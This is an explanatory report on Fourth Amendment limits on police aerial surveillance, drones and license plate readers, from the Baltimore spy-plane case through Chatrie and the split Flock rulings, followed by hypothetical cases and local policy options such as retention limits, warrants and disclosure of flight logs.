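Community advocates sued Baltimore on April 9, 2020, before its camera planes began flying. A district judge refused to stop the program, and a Fourth Circuit panel agreed 2 to 1 in November. The panel viewed the program as only short-term tracking of "pixelated dots," according to *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021). The full Fourth Circuit then reversed the panel 8 to 7 in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021).

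The city argued that there was nothing left to decide, because the planes had stopped flying and police had deleted most of the images. Chief Judge Roger Gregory wrote for the majority that police still held 14.2 percent of the images, covering about 200 criminal cases, and could look at them at any time.

Gregory's main argument followed *Carpenter*. The planes recorded everybody's movements for up to 12 hours a day, and police could go back through weeks of images to trace anyone. The gaps at night did not make the program constitutional, because *Carpenter*'s phone records had gaps too, and police can often identify a dot in the images from the house it leaves in the morning. Accessing the data was a search, so police needed a warrant.

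Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, who had written the panel's opinion, led the dissent and argued that the majority had ignored the trial judge's findings about what the planes could do. According to those findings, analysts could follow a dot in public for a few hours, lost it at dark, and could not identify the person without cameras on the ground, which police may lawfully use. Wilkinson also thought judges should be slow to stop a city with more than 300 murders a year from trying a program its elected leaders had approved. Judge Paul Niemeyer called the majority opinion the "most stunning example of judicial overreach" in his 31 years on the court, according to the Maryland State Bar Association's *Maybe City's Soaring Crime Rates Don't Justify Constant Aerial Surveillance After All*.

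The majority had the stronger position on the facts, because the auditors had found that analysts did follow one car from day to day. Wilkinson's point about elected leaders is weaker in this case than in principle, because police broke the limits on tracking and storage in the contract those leaders had approved.

The ruling binds federal courts only in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. It also came almost eight months after the last flight, so the lawsuit did not prevent any of the filming.

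Three weeks later, another federal appeals court reached a different result in *United States v. Tuggle*. Federal agents had put cameras on utility poles outside Travis Tuggle's house in Illinois and recorded it for about 18 months without a warrant. The Seventh Circuit held that this was not a search because the cameras watched one place and did not show where Tuggle went, though the judges expressed unease about where that reasoning could lead. The two rulings can be reconciled, since one is about following people around a city and the other is about watching a front yard. But together they have a strange result, because police may film a home for 18 months without a warrant but may not look up where its owner drove on a particular day.

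### Chatrie and the license plate cases

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, involved only two hours of phone location data. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police got a warrant requiring Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 meters. Google produced anonymous data on 19 users, and officers narrowed the list to nine and then three, including Okello Chatrie.

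The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected any minimum duration. Even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and a time limit means little when police can pick the hours they want from a comprehensive database. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but preferred a test based on property. Alito dissented, as he had in *Carpenter*, although his own opinion in *Jones* had supplied much of the reasoning.

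Kagan kept *Knotts* in place for simple tracking on public roads. She wrote that phones are different because people carry them into homes and doctors' offices. The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether this warrant was valid and, if not, whether prosecutors may still use the evidence because the officers acted in good faith.

Police departments and their critics immediately began arguing about what *Chatrie* means for license plate readers. In January 2026, before the ruling, a federal judge in *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026) upheld a Virginia city's network because its cameras did not capture the whole of anyone's movements. After the ruling, Judge Sara Hill of Oklahoma became one of the first federal judges to reach the opposite conclusion. A Tulsa County deputy had searched Flock's national database for a car with a California plate and found more than 50 sightings over a month.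 He stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, questioned her about her travels and found methamphetamine. Hill threw out the evidence on October 1 (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*).

Hill warned that plate readers could become like "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city." In November, Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama answered that courts must rule on the facts and not speculate about what Flock may become (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*).

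| Ruling | What police used | Period covered | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts*, 1983 | Radio beeper | Hours | No |
| *Jones*, 2012 | GPS device on a car | 28 days | Yes |
| *Carpenter*, 2018 | Phone company records | 7 days | Yes |
| *Leaders*, 2021 | Stored images from planes | Up to 45 days | Yes |
| *Tuggle*, 2021 | Cameras outside one house | 18 months | No |
| *Schmidt*, January 2026 | One city's plate readers | Continuing program | No |
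| *Chatrie*, June 2026 | Google phone locations | 2 hours | Yes |
| *Kyle*, October 2026 | National plate reader database | 1 month | Yes |

The number of location records does not explain the pattern. Google logged a phone's location about every two minutes, so two hours produced around 60 points per person, roughly as many as Kyle's car left in a month. Carpenter's phone produced about 700 in a week. A month of plate sightings reveals very little about someone's daily life, which favors the police, but under *Chatrie* the amount of information doesn't matter once there is a search, and that helps Kyle.

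Most judges have sided with the police. The day after Hill's ruling, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit against San Jose's plate readers, and Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) calls that outcome much more typical. Law360's *7th Circ. Skeptical Of Reviving License Plate Surveillance Suit* reports that a Seventh Circuit panel seemed skeptical of a similar suit against the Illinois State Police. The Norfolk case is now before the Fourth Circuit, which ruled against Baltimore's planes, so it may be the critics' best chance.

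Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar at Stanford, expects courts to divide sharply. In Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), he argues that only two positions are coherent: querying license plate data is always a Fourth Amendment search, or it never is on public roads. A rule that depended on the number of cameras would give cities a reason to stay just below the limit.

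### Three invented cases

Suppose a driver in the hypothetical town runs a red light and flees. Officers drop back, and a drone follows the car for ten minutes until it parks at a supermarket. The tracking is almost certainly not a search, because the driver was on public roads, as in *Knotts*, and the drone flew where other drones may fly. Even if a court called it a search, police could defend it on the grounds that the officers had seen the driver flee and had no time to get a warrant.

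The result could change if the driver goes home. In *Lange v. California* (2021), the Supreme Court held that chasing somebody over a minor offense does not automatically let police follow him into his house without a warrant. A drone over the house weakens the argument for rushing in, because the driver is less likely to escape unseen. Both the law and the safety argument then favor waiting outside while an officer calls a judge for a warrant.

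In the second case, detectives think a woman is selling stolen goods. Drones take turns following her for 14 hours and film her visiting a clinic, a church and a friend's apartment. No Supreme Court decision settles whether this is legal. The police could say that everything happened in public, that they chose her in advance instead of searching a database, and that a team in cars could lawfully have done the same. She could answer that no department would have spent the money on a team, so society never expected such surveillance, as Alito argued in *Jones*. Most judges would probably side with the police when the surveillance lasted a single day, though less confidently than they would have before *Chatrie*.

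In the third case, the town has kept a month of drone video, and software finds every appearance of a burglary suspect's pickup. With 600 flights a month and 20 minutes recorded on each, the town has 200 hours of video, most of it showing small areas. The truck might appear five or six times. That looks more like plate reader records than the footage from Baltimore's planes, so the ruling would probably depend on whether the judge agreed with Hill or Lewis. With ten times as many flights, or with plate readers filling the gaps, the archive would start to resemble Baltimore's, and police in the Fourth Circuit would probably need a warrant.

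The first and third cases can involve the same ten minutes of driving. Officers need no warrant to watch it live, but *Chatrie* gives the driver a serious argument that they need one to retrieve it from an archive a month later. This distinction is convenient for replacing chases, because an officer who drops back from a fleeing car needs to see it live.

### Flights tied to a call, and no patrols

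Since the Constitution barely limits short drone flights, most of the practical limits have to come from cities and states. A common one is a promise, made by both Montgomery County and Palm Springs, that drones will answer calls and not patrol. But Palm Springs police logged some flights as "extra patrol," and WIRED could not tie some of Chula Vista's flights to a call. San Francisco police give most flights a case number, but an officer can open a case without a call.

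If a city allowed drone flights only in response to 911 calls, it would ground its drones in the cases where they are most likely to replace a chase. Most pursuits begin with a traffic offense that an officer sees, and in Palm Springs a sergeant, not a caller, spotted the boy on the motorcycle. A better rule would accept either a call or an officer's request about a specific person or event, logged before the drone takes off. Judging by its log, Palm Springs would have to end its patrol flights, which are about a fifth of the total, but few others.

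### Flight logs and the video itself

Since 2022 California has required police to get approval from their elected governing body for certain equipment, including drones, and to report on its use every year. Chula Vista, San Francisco, Palm Springs and Los Angeles also publish flight data. The data can expose uncomfortable facts. A software engineer, for example, used the Los Angeles data to count drones over protests. But police decide what goes into a log, and San Francisco police made their entries vaguer in 2025. Publishing takes little work, because the drones' software records most of the information anyway. Police may reasonably want to delay entries about undercover work.

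A log also can't show what the camera filmed. When Art Castañares, who publishes the newspaper *La Prensa San Diego*, asked Chula Vista for records of a month of drone flights, the city gave him everything except the video from their 91 hours in the air, according to Law Commentary's *Videos Taken by Police Drones Could Be Public Records… Or Not*. The city claimed that all of the video was exempt from disclosure as investigative records, and a trial judge agreed.

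In December 2023 the California Court of Appeal rejected a blanket exemption for police drone video. Police may withhold video that is part of an investigation file or comes from a flight to find out whether someone broke the law. They can't use the exemption for video from flights that only checked what help was needed, such as a response to a call about a stranded motorist. Best Best & Krieger, a law firm that advises cities, notes that police may still withhold such video case by case under a separate exemption if secrecy clearly serves the public better than disclosure.

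In May 2025, four years after Castañares sued, a trial judge ordered the city to release some of the video (La Prensa San Diego, *LPSD Publisher Wins Lawsuit Over Police Drone Videos*, 2025). That August, the California Supreme Court declined for a second time to hear the city's appeal (McNabb, *California Supreme Court Declines to Review Drone Footage Disclosure Case*, 2025).

This right doesn't cover video that is part of an investigation, which includes drone video of a fleeing driver, so residents still can't check whether the drone replaced a chase. Releasing the rest takes work. If blurring faces and plates took ten hours for each hour of video, 91 hours of video would take one employee more than five months. Having an outside auditor watch a random sample of flights would cost less, and the auditor would also see the investigation video that residents can't.

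### Deleting what police don't need

New Hampshire requires police to delete plate scans within three minutes unless the plate matches a list of wanted vehicles. Virginia allows 21 days. Washington adopted a 21-day limit in March 2026 and restricted use of the cameras to felonies and the more serious misdemeanors, according to a news summary in *Articles & Evidence*, a page on the campaign site Stop Flock.

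How long police can keep the records matters a great deal. Kyle's car left about 50 sightings in a month. Under a 21-day limit, the deputy would have found around 35, enough to draw the same conclusions about her. Under the 48-hour limit that New York campaigners want, he would have found three or four. That limit would make it harder for detectives to investigate crimes that came to light late, although they could ask to preserve particular records before the deadline. It would not hinder police looking for a driver who has just fled.

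A retention rule can fail, as it did in Baltimore, where police kept most images long past the promised 45 days. In January 2021, with the lawsuit pending and the audit published, the police and the company deleted 85.8 percent of the images, keeping only those from within 15 minutes and a quarter of a mile of a suspect's track. They could have written that limit into the original contract.

### Warrants for long tracking

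Florida law generally bars police from gathering evidence by drone without a warrant, but makes exceptions for imminent danger to life and for preventing a suspect's imminent escape. So Florida officers can send a drone after a fleeing driver but should need a warrant to follow the hypothetical suspect for 14 hours. A city elsewhere could write the same distinction into its drone policy, for example by requiring a warrant to follow anyone for more than two hours.

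A warrant requirement would hamper police use of drones only slightly, because batteries and staffing already make long follows rare. Warrants are also quicker to get than they used to be. In 2014 Roberts mentioned a jurisdiction where judges had signed emailed warrants in under 15 minutes. The requirement would hamper the use of plate readers much more, because officers routinely search past sightings, often without enough evidence for a warrant. Experts told Smalley that the systems would become much less valuable to police, which critics may regard as the purpose of the rule.

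### Drones over protests

Vermont bars police from using drones to collect or keep data on people protesting peacefully, though officers may use them to watch live for public safety. Other states have moved toward allowing police drones over crowds. Florida decided in 2021 to let police use drones to watch crowds of 50 or more people. Illinois, which restricts police drones more than most states, allowed them at parades and similar events in 2023, after a gunman killed seven people at a July 4 parade in Highland Park.

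As far as anyone outside the department can tell, Los Angeles police followed a weaker rule. Their policy bars recording to identify peaceful protesters but not flying over them, so the flights over the two protests in early 2026 broke no rule by themselves. If the city had banned flights until officers ordered the crowd to leave, police could not have made nine flights in March. Commanders would have lost an early view of the crowd, which has some safety value, and marchers would have spent most of the afternoon without a drone overhead. An exception for a reported weapon or assault would further reduce the loss to police, but police would decide when it applied.

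### Limits on the companies

A city can also ban its supplier from sharing the data, reusing it or adding new features without a public vote. Laws against sharing have a poor record so far. The sheriff of Marin County, California, shared license plate data with immigration authorities and out-of-state agencies despite the state's ban, and stopped only under a settlement in May 2022, seven months after the ACLU and EFF sued. Three years later the attorney general was still finding departments whose systems were open to outsiders.

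Technical limits would probably hold better. If a company's software refuses searches from outside the state, an officer can't break the rule by accident or by typing a vague reason. Police would lose some useful help, though. A stolen car may cross a state line within an hour, and other agencies may refuse to share their data in return.

Some cities have ended their plate reader contracts instead of trying to write better ones. More than 80 have canceled or declined to renew, according to Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*. In El Cerrito, California, the council voted 3 to 2 in May 2026 not to renew with Flock, saving $315,000 over three years by the ACLU's count. The city's own cameras can no longer add data to anyone's database, but its officers have lost one of the easiest ways to find a car after letting it go.
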